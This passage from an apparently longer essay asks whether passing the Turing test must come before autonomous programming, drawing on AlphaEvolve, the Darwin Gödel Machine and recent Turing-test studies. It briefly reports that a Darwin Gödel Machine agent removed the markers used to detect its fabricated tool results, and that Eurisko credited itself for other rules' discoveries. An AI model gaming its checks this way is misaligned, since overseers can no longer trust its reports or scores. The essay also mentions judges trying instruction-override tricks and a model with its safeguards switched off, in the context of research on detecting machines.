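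AlphaDev treated programming as a single-player game in which each move added an instruction. After each move, the system received the program so far and the contents of the processor's registers and memory after running it. It earned rewards for programs that were correct and short or fast, and it learned which moves were promising by playing, without reading any human text. Its routine for sorting three numbers used 17 instructions, while the best human version used 18. For five numbers it needed 42 instead of 46, and for four it only equalled the human 28. The routine for three numbers was shorter because two of the numbers were already in order by a certain point, so the code could find the smallest of all three without checking the larger of those two. Engineers added AlphaDev's routines to a standard library for the C++ programming language.

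AlphaDev shows that a machine can write better code than experts without understanding any human language. But its routines are a few dozen instructions long, and people had chosen the problem and defined success exactly. Building and maintaining software from a goal takes much more than that, so AlphaDev doesn't refute the claim that autonomous programming requires the ability to converse like an adult.

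AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, handles a much wider range of problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a population of programs that improves by a process resembling natural selection. A language model takes some of the better programs and alters them, and an evaluator, usually one that the user has written, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns code for computing on encrypted data, sets out the steps:

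1. A human programmer supplies instructions for the task, a first version of the code and the evaluator.
2. The system picks programs from its database and puts them into prompts for language models, which write modifications.
3. It compiles the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, and the process repeats.

A search that keeps only the best program tends to get stuck, as the sorting routine did at three steps. AlphaEvolve is therefore also designed to keep its programs varied, for instance in length and complexity, because a slower program may contain the beginnings of a better method.

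One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a way of multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, which used a method from 1969, took 49. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, also lists uses in scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up the code for matrix multiplication. The last is close to self-improvement, since much of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Other groups have built similar systems. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems, so the method doesn't depend on one company's unpublished software.

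The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies the same loop to the program doing the programming. It is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Yampolskiy classes such designs with brute-force searches that are infeasible in practice. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead of requiring a proof. It starts with a coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. The agent examines records of tasks it has failed and proposes a change to its own code. The system tests the modified agent on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it works. Any agent in the archive can be modified to produce the next one. The best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of tasks from real software projects, up from 20 per cent for the first one. The underlying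 language model stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and working methods.

### What the language models concede

All of AlphaDev's successors described here get their proposals from language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, including code. This gives considerable support to the view that language comes first, because AlphaDev, which used no language, could write only tiny routines, while the systems that handle many kinds of problem rely on these models. AlphaEvolve also gets its instructions through language. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with the system, reports that users give it a problem statement in ordinary language to help the model understand their intent. The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on language too, since the tasks used to score its agents are problem reports that people wrote in English for other programmers.

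None of this requires the model to pass for a person. The loop doesn't test conversation, so a model that proposed excellent code but conversed badly would score just as well. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from ordinary prose in the training data and how much from code. Still, a system built around a language model that can also chat is a poor counterexample to the prerequisite claim, however little it chats on the job.

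### Dijkstra's case for exact notation

Perhaps people should stop asking for programs in ordinary language, as the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979). He doubted that instructing machines in our native languages would make less work for people, though he agreed that it would make more for the machine. Two parties who work together also have to communicate, and a badly chosen way of communicating can make more work for both.

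His evidence came mainly from mathematics. He argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and that modern mathematics took off only when people such as Descartes and Leibniz designed symbols for it. Formal symbols let schoolchildren do what once took genius, because a few simple rules exclude nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He thought that if people had only ever been able to address computers in their native languages, computer science would have consisted mainly of working out how to get from those languages to a well-defined formal system, which might have taken a few thousand years.

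If Dijkstra is right, interpreting vague requests matters less than the language-first argument assumes, because people could state exactly what they wanted and leave the machine to write the code. The evaluators in AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve are exact statements of this kind. But a person then has to write the specification, so the machine isn't programming autonomously. This would not have troubled Dijkstra, who was arguing about how people should program, not how to replace them.

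Ambiguity is also useful to the person making the request. A clinic manager who asks for "some slots" for emergencies may not have decided how many and may be happy to let the programmer suggest a number. In an exact notation, she would have to choose a number before seeing the system work. Dijkstra's argument is strongest when mistakes have serious consequences and people already know what they want, and weaker for software whose users find out what they want by trying it.

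### Choosing what to measure

An evaluator doesn't remove the need to understand people if writing it requires understanding them. With AlphaEvolve, writing the evaluator can take longer than anything else. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts in the subject worked over many months to find the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer the system towards valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only as results came in. Rich and Waters had observed much the same thing about people who ask for accounting systems, though here the problems were mathematical and the users were experts.

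Suppose the clinic asks a machine to reduce the share of appointments that patients miss, which a computer can easily count. The machine might find that the best-scoring booking system turns away anyone who has ever missed an appointment. The manager would add a rule against this. The next version might offer appointments only at six in the morning, when only the most determined patients would book. With each correction, the manager spells out something else she had taken for granted.

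Programs do find such loopholes. Eurisko, a program that the researcher Douglas Lenat built around 1980, gave its rules of thumb higher ratings when they contributed to valuable discoveries. One rule quickly earned nearly the top rating, and Lenat found that it only added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something good. In an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers wanted an agent to stop making up the results of tools it hadn't run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up results.

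The usual reply is that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. It is easy to see whether a list is in order, and a few lines of code can confirm that a timetable has no clashes, even if making the timetable takes hours. People also need to write an evaluator only once, after which a machine can try millions of programs without their help. When the goal is to reduce running time or memory use, the new program's output can be checked against the existing program's, as with the sorting routine.

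This reply works for making programs more efficient, but to become more intelligent, a machine needs a measure of intelligence. Yampolskiy points out that a change to a general-purpose system may improve it in one area and make it worse in another, so it is hard to say whether the new version is better. He suggests that IQ tests suited to machines could give an approximate score. A benchmark of programming tasks is another possible measure, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used one. It did get better at the kind of work in the benchmark, but people had collected those tasks and decided they were worth doing.

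A machine could also write its own evaluators, but it would then have to know what its users cared about. It would again need to understand the manager's email to evaluate a program for the clinic, though not to evaluate a faster sorting routine. The evaluator argument therefore supports programming without conversation in roughly the cases where the language argument was already weak.

### Why earlier programs stalled

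Even a perfect evaluator can't help a search that never tries the right program. Suppose a processor has a hundred possible instructions and the best routine is 17 instructions long. There are 10³⁴ programs of that length. A machine that tested a billion every second would need about twenty million times the age of the universe to test them all. Each additional instruction would multiply that time by a hundred.

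According to Hall, this held back the programs that came closest to improving themselves, which were AM, written by Lenat in the 1970s, and its successor Eurisko. AM started with elementary ideas about sets and a collection of rules of thumb for finding interesting new ideas, and it rediscovered the prime numbers, among other things. Eurisko could also modify its own rules of thumb. Both appeared to work well at first, then stopped making progress. Hall reports that genetic programming, which breeds new programs from the best of a random population, runs into the same limit on complexity.

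Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown later offered an explanation. AM stored mathematical ideas as short programs in Lisp, a language that itself rests on mathematical ideas, so a small change to one of those programs often produced another sensible piece of mathematics. Rules of thumb for making discoveries required much longer programs, and small changes to those mostly produced nonsense. *Singularity Analysis*, an early essay by Yudkowsky, describes Eurisko's great weakness as its inability to program new domains. Eurisko could refine what Lenat had given it, but it needed him whenever a problem had to be represented differently.

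Hall defended self-improvement by pointing to evolution, which also searches and builds on what it finds. Every new structure increases the number of possible next steps, so by that reasoning evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, some technique must keep the search manageable as complexity grows, and Hall thought programmers might be able to adapt it. But he couldn't say what the technique was, and evolution took billions of years. Yudkowsky was reluctant to copy evolution. He wrote that it can hardly ever make two changes that help together but do harm separately, while human designers plan such changes all the time.

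Language models have made the search far less blind. A model trained on many programs can replace a whole method at once, changing twenty lines that only make sense together, and a useful share of its proposals will at least run. This is a good answer to the objection from AM and Eurisko, but it makes the case for programming first depend on what machines have learned from human writing. AlphaDev avoided this dependence by learning from its own games which instructions were worth trying, though only for very short programs.

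Hall himself expected language to come before programming. He thought that a properly structured AI might well program better than a person of similar general ability, but automatic programming was so undeveloped in 2007 that he predicted the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Hall was forecasting which ability would come first, whereas Jilk (2017), in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, made the stronger claim that an AI can't sustain an uncontrolled intelligence explosion without a faculty for concepts and language that works much as the human one does. If Jilk is right, a loop like AlphaEvolve's could keep finding faster code for years without setting off such an explosion, unless the model making the proposals had that faculty.

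## The case that the Turing test is the wrong threshold

Even if Hall and Jilk are right that language matters most, the Turing test may be a poor measure of whether a machine has mastered it. Critics argue that a machine could pass without any understanding, and that a highly intelligent machine could fail. In either case, the result would be weak evidence of whether the machine is ready to program.

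### How to pass without understanding anything

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that would pass the Turing test without thinking. A person can type only so much in an hour-long test, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagined a team of programmers listing every conversation in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. It answers each later sentence the same way, using only conversations that match everything said so far. The machine would have a sensible answer to everything, but Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

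Block argued that sensible conversation isn't enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine that converses by giving replies a team wrote in advance to imitate Aunt Bertha. If the team had imitated a software engineer instead, the machine could answer a request for a short program with working code. The person asking might not care whether it had thought about the problem, but this wouldn't be autonomous programming, because people would have written every line beforehand. And if Aunt Bertha can't program, a machine that imitates her will say that it can't either, and will still pass the Turing test.

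*Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) calculates that nobody could build a machine that passes the test by storing every possible conversation. Each extra bit of information in a conversation doubles the number of conversations the machine has to store. Shieber, a computer scientist, took an estimate that the whole universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits and generously raised it to 10²⁰⁰. Even that much storage would run out after about 670 doublings. English carries roughly one bit per character, so 670 bits is about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Shieber later reduced the limit to a few seconds, as *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports.

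Shieber also dealt with machines that pass by luck. A machine that can reply sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations has about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of managing 750 out of 1,000 chosen at random. But Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, added that he had defeated only Block's argument, and that another argument might still show that a machine could pass without being intelligent.

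A program can also pass by lowering the judges' expectations, which takes far less storage. In June 2014, 30 judges at the Royal Society in London held five-minute typed conversations with people and programs. One of the programs, Eugene Goostman, convinced ten judges that it was human. The organisers had set the pass mark at 30 per cent, a figure taken from Turing's prediction. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a machine had passed for the first time.

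The program Eugene Goostman claimed to be a 13-year-old boy from Odessa. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, its developers had put more effort than their rivals into giving it a personality and a life history. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported the criticism that this character masked the program's odd responses. A judge could blame a silly answer about mortgages on the boy's age, or a clumsy sentence on his English. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reported that AI experts, including one of the college's professors, rejected the claim that the program had passed.

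The contest is weak evidence about adult-level language because nobody expects a boy of 13 to know what an adult knows. He might well be unaware that a booking system has to hide patients' names from other patients. He could also refuse any request for a program without arousing suspicion.

*The flawed Turing test*, a post on LessWrong, uses Goodhart's law to argue that we should expect machines to pass the Turing test through tricks. The law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. The first machine to pass will probably be one built to pass, using whatever tricks work on judges. The objection is weaker against a machine built for another purpose that also passes.

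### How an intelligent machine could fail

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, had the opposite worry, that the test would reject nearly every intelligent machine. He agreed with Turing that any machine that passed would be intelligent. He imagined an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Its two philosophers can't agree on a definition of flight, so they certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. French called this a test for "flight as practiced by a Nordic seagull", which helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and hummingbirds would all fail.

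In the Turing test, the judge can catch a machine by asking about associations that people pick up unconsciously over a lifetime. French suggested asking both players to rate "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Most English speakers will find the first awful, perhaps because it suggests "ugh" and "blob", and the second sweet, because it suggests "snuggly". The judge asks a group of people the same questions beforehand, then picks as human the player whose ratings are closer to their average. The words aren't in any dictionary, so the machine can't look them up. French concluded that only something that had experienced the world as we do could pass. Even a person with eyes on their knees would eventually give themselves away, because riding a bicycle or walking down a crowded corridor would be so different for them.

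French was probably too pessimistic about what machines can learn without a body. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer could answer subcognitive questions using statistics from large collections of text, since people's associations affect what they write. French still disagreed in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012). He gave the example of asking players to put their palms together, fold down their middle fingers and try to separate each of the other pairs. Anyone with hands discovers that the ring fingers won't separate. He admitted that a machine might find this answer on the web, but thought there were thousands of similar questions and predicted that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future. Language models have since passed some versions of the test.

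French's argument about what the test measures doesn't depend on that prediction. Whether your ring fingers separate has no bearing on whether you can write a program that arranges text in lines. If passing required a human life, and programming required the ability to pass, then a machine would have to live a human life before it could write a text formatter, which is very hard to believe. Some of the associations French had in mind do matter for software, though. A programmer writing reminders for a clinic relies on much the same feeling for words to keep them from sounding like threats. But a machine needs only enough of this to write acceptable reminders, and it could ask someone at the clinic to read them.

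None of this contradicts Turing, who, as Shieber notes, offered the test only as a sufficient condition for intelligence. People who treat the test as a prerequisite for programming make it a necessary condition, which Turing did not do.

### Hiding what a machine does well

A machine may also fail the Turing test because it is better than a person at something. Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), pointed out that a player has to conceal any inhuman talent, and wrote that researchers who aimed to pass would end up making "an artificial con artist". One winner of the Loebner competition, an annual contest based on the test, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford thought this clever but didn't want such tricks to be central to their field.

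A machine can fail the Turing test by programming too well. Suppose the judge asks both players to write a routine that finds a doctor's first free appointment. The human takes twenty minutes and forgets that the day might be full. A machine that returned a perfect routine in two seconds would lose, so it has to wait, and perhaps include a mistake of its own. To do this convincingly, it has to know how long a person would take and which mistakes a person would make, neither of which matters to the clinic. In *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (Hofstadter, 1981), a character describes a program that would add up a bill just as a shop clerk does, with careless mistakes and doodles on the paper. Such a program might teach us how clerks work, but it would be a poor choice for a cash register.

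Hayes and Ford mainly objected to the Turing test as a research goal. They compared it to the old ambition to build a machine that flew like a bird, and argued that aviation advanced quickly only after engineers gave up imitation and worked separately on problems such as lift and stability. They also objected that the test measures only complete success. In Turing's original game, a man who failed to seem feminine in a tenth of what he said would almost always lose, so the result wouldn't show how close he had come.

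That would be a serious fault in a warning sign, because people need to see a machine approaching the threshold. But Hayes and Ford overstate the problem. Researchers can count how many judges a machine fools, or measure how long a judge takes to identify it, and both figures can rise gradually. The figures also depend on the judges, though. If people learn to recognise machine writing, a machine's score can fall while its abilities stay the same.

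### The unrestricted test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that most of these complaints were about weak versions of the test. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986) summarises his essay *Can Machines Think?*, which concluded that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions were widespread. Dennett chaired the committee that ran the Loebner competition for three years, but in his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008) he called the competition a "truncated, dumbed down version" of Turing's idea.

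Dennett explained the test's strength by inventing a similar one for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a city that offers all of them almost certainly has much else. Similarly, a machine that can explain a joke, comfort a widow and argue about a sonnet must have many abilities that the judge doesn't test.

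A skilled judge may ask for anything that a person can type. Turing's own examples include a sonnet and a chess problem, which go well beyond chat. A program is text too, so the judge could paste in the clinic manager's email and ask for a booking system. But the test doesn't require judges to ask for anything so difficult. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) includes questions about daily activities, the weather and the view from the window, and answers to such questions don't show whether a player can program.

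Whether the Turing test covers programming depends as much on the human player as on the judge. Turing's imagined player declines to write a sonnet, and most adults would decline to write a booking system. If the human player can't program, the machine can also refuse without being identified. But if the judge knows that the human is a professional programmer, a refusal identifies the machine. The test then covers programming, provided it lasts long enough to write and repair a real piece of software.

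| Version of the test | What a pass shows about programming | Could a machine pass before it can program? |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes with an average judge | Almost nothing | Yes |
| A day with a skilled judge, against an adult who can't program | That the machine has the language and everyday knowledge to understand many requests | Yes, by refusing to write code |
| Several weeks with a skilled judge, against a professional programmer | That the machine can build and repair software about as well as its opponent | No |

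Dennett's defence therefore creates a problem for anyone who wants the test to be an early milestone. A wider test makes a pass more convincing, but it also includes more programming. In the version that lasts several weeks, a machine has to program in order to pass, so the pass would come too late to serve as a warning. The language-first argument needs the one-day version, which leaves programming out. But even a clear pass in that version would show only that the machine had met the supposed condition for programming, not that it could program.

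### Testing the work instead

Several researchers have proposed tests in which a machine doesn't have to pretend to be human. In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque suggested using pairs of sentences in which a small change alters whom a pronoun refers to. He called them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had published an example in 1972. In that example, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence, and the machine has to say who "they" are. Each question has one right answer, so a machine can't pass by charming a judge or posing as a teenager.

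In the first public Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2016, the best program answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly. By 2019, language models were scoring above 90 per cent, close to the human level. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, written by some of the researchers who had helped develop the test, later reviewed its history. One of the successful models, RoBERTa, was designed to fill in missing words and couldn't write a program. Winograd schemas test one small part of what a programmer needs to read the manager's email, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a machine can program.

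Tony Hoare, a computer scientist who spent his career on methods for proving programs correct, wanted to test how well a machine understands code. In *Tony Hoare on the Turing Centenary*, he expected computers to answer a programmer's general questions about a program at every stage of its development. People would then see that the computer understood the program's details better than the programmer did. It couldn't answer every question perfectly, since Turing had proved that no computer can always tell whether a program will ever finish running. Hoare thought Turing would accept this kind of question-answering as the software engineering equivalent of his test.

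Hoare's test is much closer to programming, and a machine that passed might be very good at finding faults in its own code. But he added that the programmer would still understand the program's purpose much better. A machine could pass by explaining exactly which records each line of the booking system displays, without realising that one patient shouldn't see another's. The test would show whether a machine can analyse programs, but a human would still have to decide what they are for.

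The AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed the broadest replacement in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). He complained that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had become a term of hype and that the Turing test couldn't reliably detect AGI. In his "Turing-AGI Test", a judge designs several days of work that a person could do remotely, using a computer with internet access. The judge might train the machine to work in a call centre, then have it take calls and give it feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional. Because the judge makes up the tasks, developers can't prepare for them as they can for a fixed set of questions.

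Whether Ng's test would settle the matter depends on the work the judge chooses. A machine that handles calls well may still be unable to write software. But if the judge plays the clinic manager, sends the vague email, answers questions, and changes her mind on the third day about emergency slots, a pass would be direct evidence that the machine can turn an informal request into a working program. A few days is too short to show that it can maintain the system for years. A pass also wouldn't give advance notice, because the machine would already be programming.

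## What recent Turing tests show

Some language models can now pass a short Turing test with ordinary people as judges if someone tells them what kind of person to imitate. The language-first argument depends on a much harder version, in which a skilled judge questions the machine for a day. It is unclear how much understanding a machine needs to pass the short test.

The best evidence comes from the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who released their first results in March 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a longer version of the experiment.

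### Five minutes with two strangers

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds of the three-party game, four as the judge and four as the human player. The judge chatted in two windows side by side for up to five minutes, with a limit of 300 characters per message, and then had to decide. A typical conversation had eight messages, about four from each side.

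The main models tested were GPT-4.5, made by OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1, made by Meta. Each played some games with a persona prompt, which told it to talk like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. In other games it had only a basic prompt, which explained the game and told it to convince the judge that it was human. Jones and Bergen also tested an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, with the basic prompt, and the 1960s program ELIZA. They used ELIZA as a check on the judges, because if judges couldn't identify even that program, the test would show only that they weren't trying.

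The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. Judges guessing at random would pick it half the time. There were 1,023 games in all.

| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
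| GPT-4.5 with basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o with basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if judges did no better than chance at telling it from a person but could still identify ELIZA as a machine. GPT-4.5 exceeded this standard when prompted to adopt a persona. Both groups of judges picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person.

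LLaMa-3.1's pass is less secure, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The students picked it as the human in 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate of about 36 to 55 per cent. At 36 per cent, they would correctly identify it as the machine nearly two times in three.

The 50 per cent standard is much stricter than the 30 per cent pass mark of the 2014 Royal Society contest. GPT-4.5 would have passed by the older standard even with the basic prompt, although judges identified it as the machine nearly two-thirds of the time. ELIZA would have narrowly failed among the Prolific participants.

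Judges can pick a machine as the human more often than they pick the real person. They can only compare each player with their ideas of how people and machines behave, and either idea may be wrong. Some judges picked ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

Five minutes may be too short to identify a machine, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games, each lasting fifteen minutes, with new Prolific participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the persona prompt. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. Even with the extra time, judges couldn't reliably identify either language model.

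The longer time limit may have helped judges a little. LLaMa-3.1 and ELIZA both did worse than they had with Prolific participants in the five-minute games, although either drop could be due to chance. Within the longer games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. GPT-5 also scored lower than GPT-4.5, at 59 per cent against 76 per cent, but both the model and the time limit had changed, so it's unclear which mattered.

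### The same model with different instructions

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36 to 73 per cent without changing the model's training or its knowledge of the world. The extra instructions described a way of talking and taught the model nothing about clinics or computer programs.

We can't tell from these two scores whether GPT-4.5 had an adult's command of language, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the test as a threshold. If it did, the students who caught it 72 per cent of the time with the basic prompt must have noticed something other than a lack of understanding. If it didn't, most of the judges missed the lack when the model was given the persona prompt.

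Jones and Bergen argue that the prompt doesn't undermine the pass, because every AI system needs instructions. Without any, a language model would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. They also point out that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. Both points are reasonable if the question is whether a machine can pass for a person. But when a model passes then depends partly on when somebody finds the right prompt. Jones and Bergen chose theirs after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier experiment. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says it is relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from people.

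The failure with the basic prompt may still reveal a weakness. "Convince the judge that you are human" leaves the machine to work out what will seem human to a stranger in a short chat. Most adults would guess that they shouldn't sound like an encyclopedia. Jones and Bergen concluded that even very capable models couldn't easily work out such things without being told.

A newer model has since suggested its own prompt. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a Turing test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They told it about the experiment and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model a believable imitator. ChatGPT proposed playing a Finn aged 18 to 35 who was studying or working, and who should come across as ordinary rather than intelligent or helpful. The character could forget details, dodge questions and contradict itself slightly. Segersven and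 Henttonen used this prompt in every game, adding only an instruction to write about as much as the human player had written.

Thirty-six people completed the experiment in May 2026, each judging one game while answering questions in another. Each question went to a person and the model, and the judge saw both answers together. Judges had to ask at least three questions before giving a final verdict. Seventeen judges were right, sixteen were wrong, and three were too unsure to count either way.

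Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the model would fail. Finnish makes up a small share of the text that models learn from, and spoken Finnish is quite different from the formal Finnish that Finns usually publish in. In earlier experiments of this kind, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority.

The test included only 36 games, so judges who could identify the human 60 per cent of the time would usually produce a result that looks like guessing. Matching the length of the answers removed a clue that might have given the model away. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each on average, so the test wasn't much more searching than a five-minute chat.

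### What the judges asked

Most judges don't ask the kind of question that would reveal whether a machine understands the world as an adult does. In 61 per cent of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the judge made small talk about things like the other player's day or job. In half, the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, such as the chess problem and the sum in Turing's paper. (A game could fall into several of these groups.)

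Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the most popular and least useful, perhaps because models have learned from a great deal of writing about both. Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges, so it isn't certain that the tactics themselves worked.

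Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing the writing style or the flow of the conversation. Verdicts based on how directly a player answered questions, or on what a player didn't know, tended to be more accurate. One judge correctly identified a player as human because the player didn't know something that any AI should know. Hayes and Ford complained that a machine that knows too much to seem human has to hide its knowledge.

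In 23 assessments, the Finnish judges gave colloquial language as evidence that a human had written an answer, and they were right only twice. One judge asked what advice the players would give to their ten-year-old selves. The model's answer was not to worry so much about what others think, written with a colloquial verb form and a missing comma. The person's answer was to start exercising earlier and to buy Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge took the model for the human because of its writing style, though the advice about Bitcoin was much more specific. Judges who tested for the known abilities and limits of language models did better, but there were too few such cases to be sure.

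Small talk does require some understanding. A machine has to recognise a joke and remember what it has already said about its job. Jones and Bergen add that a model can't succeed in the three-party game on simple tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than about half the real people it meets. This is a good reply to the suggestion that the models differ from ELIZA only in having better slang. But the real people were also exchanging a few lines of small talk, so most of what they understood never came up. A judge who sees four short answers from each player can't tell which of them would know to hide patients' names in a booking system.

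A judge who knows a subject well may be harder to fool. Segersven had earlier taken part in a Turing test among rock climbers. The language model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Questions about experience worked poorly for Jones and Bergen's judges, who asked strangers about life in general, but they seem to have worked better for the climbers, who asked about something they had done themselves.

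### A test closer to Turing's instructions

In a study revised in August 2026, Temtsin, Kaber, Proudfoot and Bartneck got almost the opposite result. They tried to follow Turing's paper closely and had judges play a three-player game against GPT-4 Turbo with no time limit. They also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, for the comparison he had described. Each game had 37 trials, and only one judge mistook the model for the human.

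That is less than 3 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt. The two tests used different models as well as different rules, so the gap alone doesn't show that Jones and Bergen's rules were too lenient. GPT-4 Turbo is older than both GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, which scored only 21 per cent in the five-minute games without a persona. Jones and Bergen also mention that judges in earlier three-party tests identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. A weak model could therefore account for much of the gap. To find out, researchers could test GPT-4 Turbo in five-minute games with a persona prompt, or a newer model with unlimited time.

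The man's success rate in the original game matters because it may set a pass mark other than 50 per cent. If judges picked the man as the woman in 30 per cent of games, a machine that fooled its judges equally often would meet Turing's comparison but fail Jones and Bergen's. If men won 60 per cent of the time, the 56 per cent that LLaMa-3.1 scored with its persona prompt would no longer be enough. GPT-4 Turbo is very unlikely to pass under either comparison, because it fooled hardly anybody.

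The comparison with a man pretending to be a woman is fairer in one respect, since both he and the machine are pretending. In Jones and Bergen's test, the human players only had to be themselves, but nobody coached them on how to seem human. The model had instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, and the human players might have done better with the same instructions.

### How much a better judge can see

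The largest recent study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues), appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. It covered 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. The researchers call them "Turing-like" because most judges looked at a finished answer or conversation and said whether a human or a machine had produced it, without questioning anyone themselves.

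The preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* reports that judges recognised the machine's side of a conversation only 47 per cent of the time and the human's side 66 per cent of the time. But when judges could question a person and GPT-3.5 live, on topics of their choice, they identified the machine in every game. The model sometimes refused a question on the grounds that it was an AI, and the speed and length of its replies were probably clues too.

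GPT-3.5 was an old model by 2026, and its safety training hurt its chances of passing. Zhang and colleagues ran another live test with 28 people and a version of LLaMA-3 whose safeguards they had switched off. Judges no longer identified the machine every time, but they got better at it as they exchanged more messages. Jones and Bergen found no such effect within their fifteen-minute games. Extra time may help only when the model has a weakness to find and the judge knows where to look.

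It isn't clear how much expertise helps judges. The 33 AI experts in Zhang and colleagues' study recognised machine-made answers more often than other people did, but were no better at recognising human ones. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better as judges. Daily use may teach people how a chatbot's helpful answers sound, which is little use for recognising one that is imitating a bored student. Zhang's judges improved only slightly after a short period of practice with feedback, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

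Computer programs can be good judges, but they seem to need training. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on many labelled examples of human and machine answers, and the classifiers beat untrained people at most of the tasks. Chatbots without that training may do much worse. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven chatbots acted as judges and identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. The trained classifiers show that machine writing can still differ from human writing in ways that most people miss. But those differences may have nothing to do with understanding, since a classifier can detect an unusual choice of words in a sensible answer.

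Zhang and colleagues also compared how well image-captioning models wrote captions with how often they passed for human. GIT scored higher than BLIP on a standard measure of caption quality, but BLIP's captions fooled more judges. Across the models, caption quality had little relation to passing for human. We would expect this result if the Turing test mostly measures imitation. It is only indirect evidence about coding, though, because the models wrote captions rather than programs and some of them were old.

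### What a day with an expert would add

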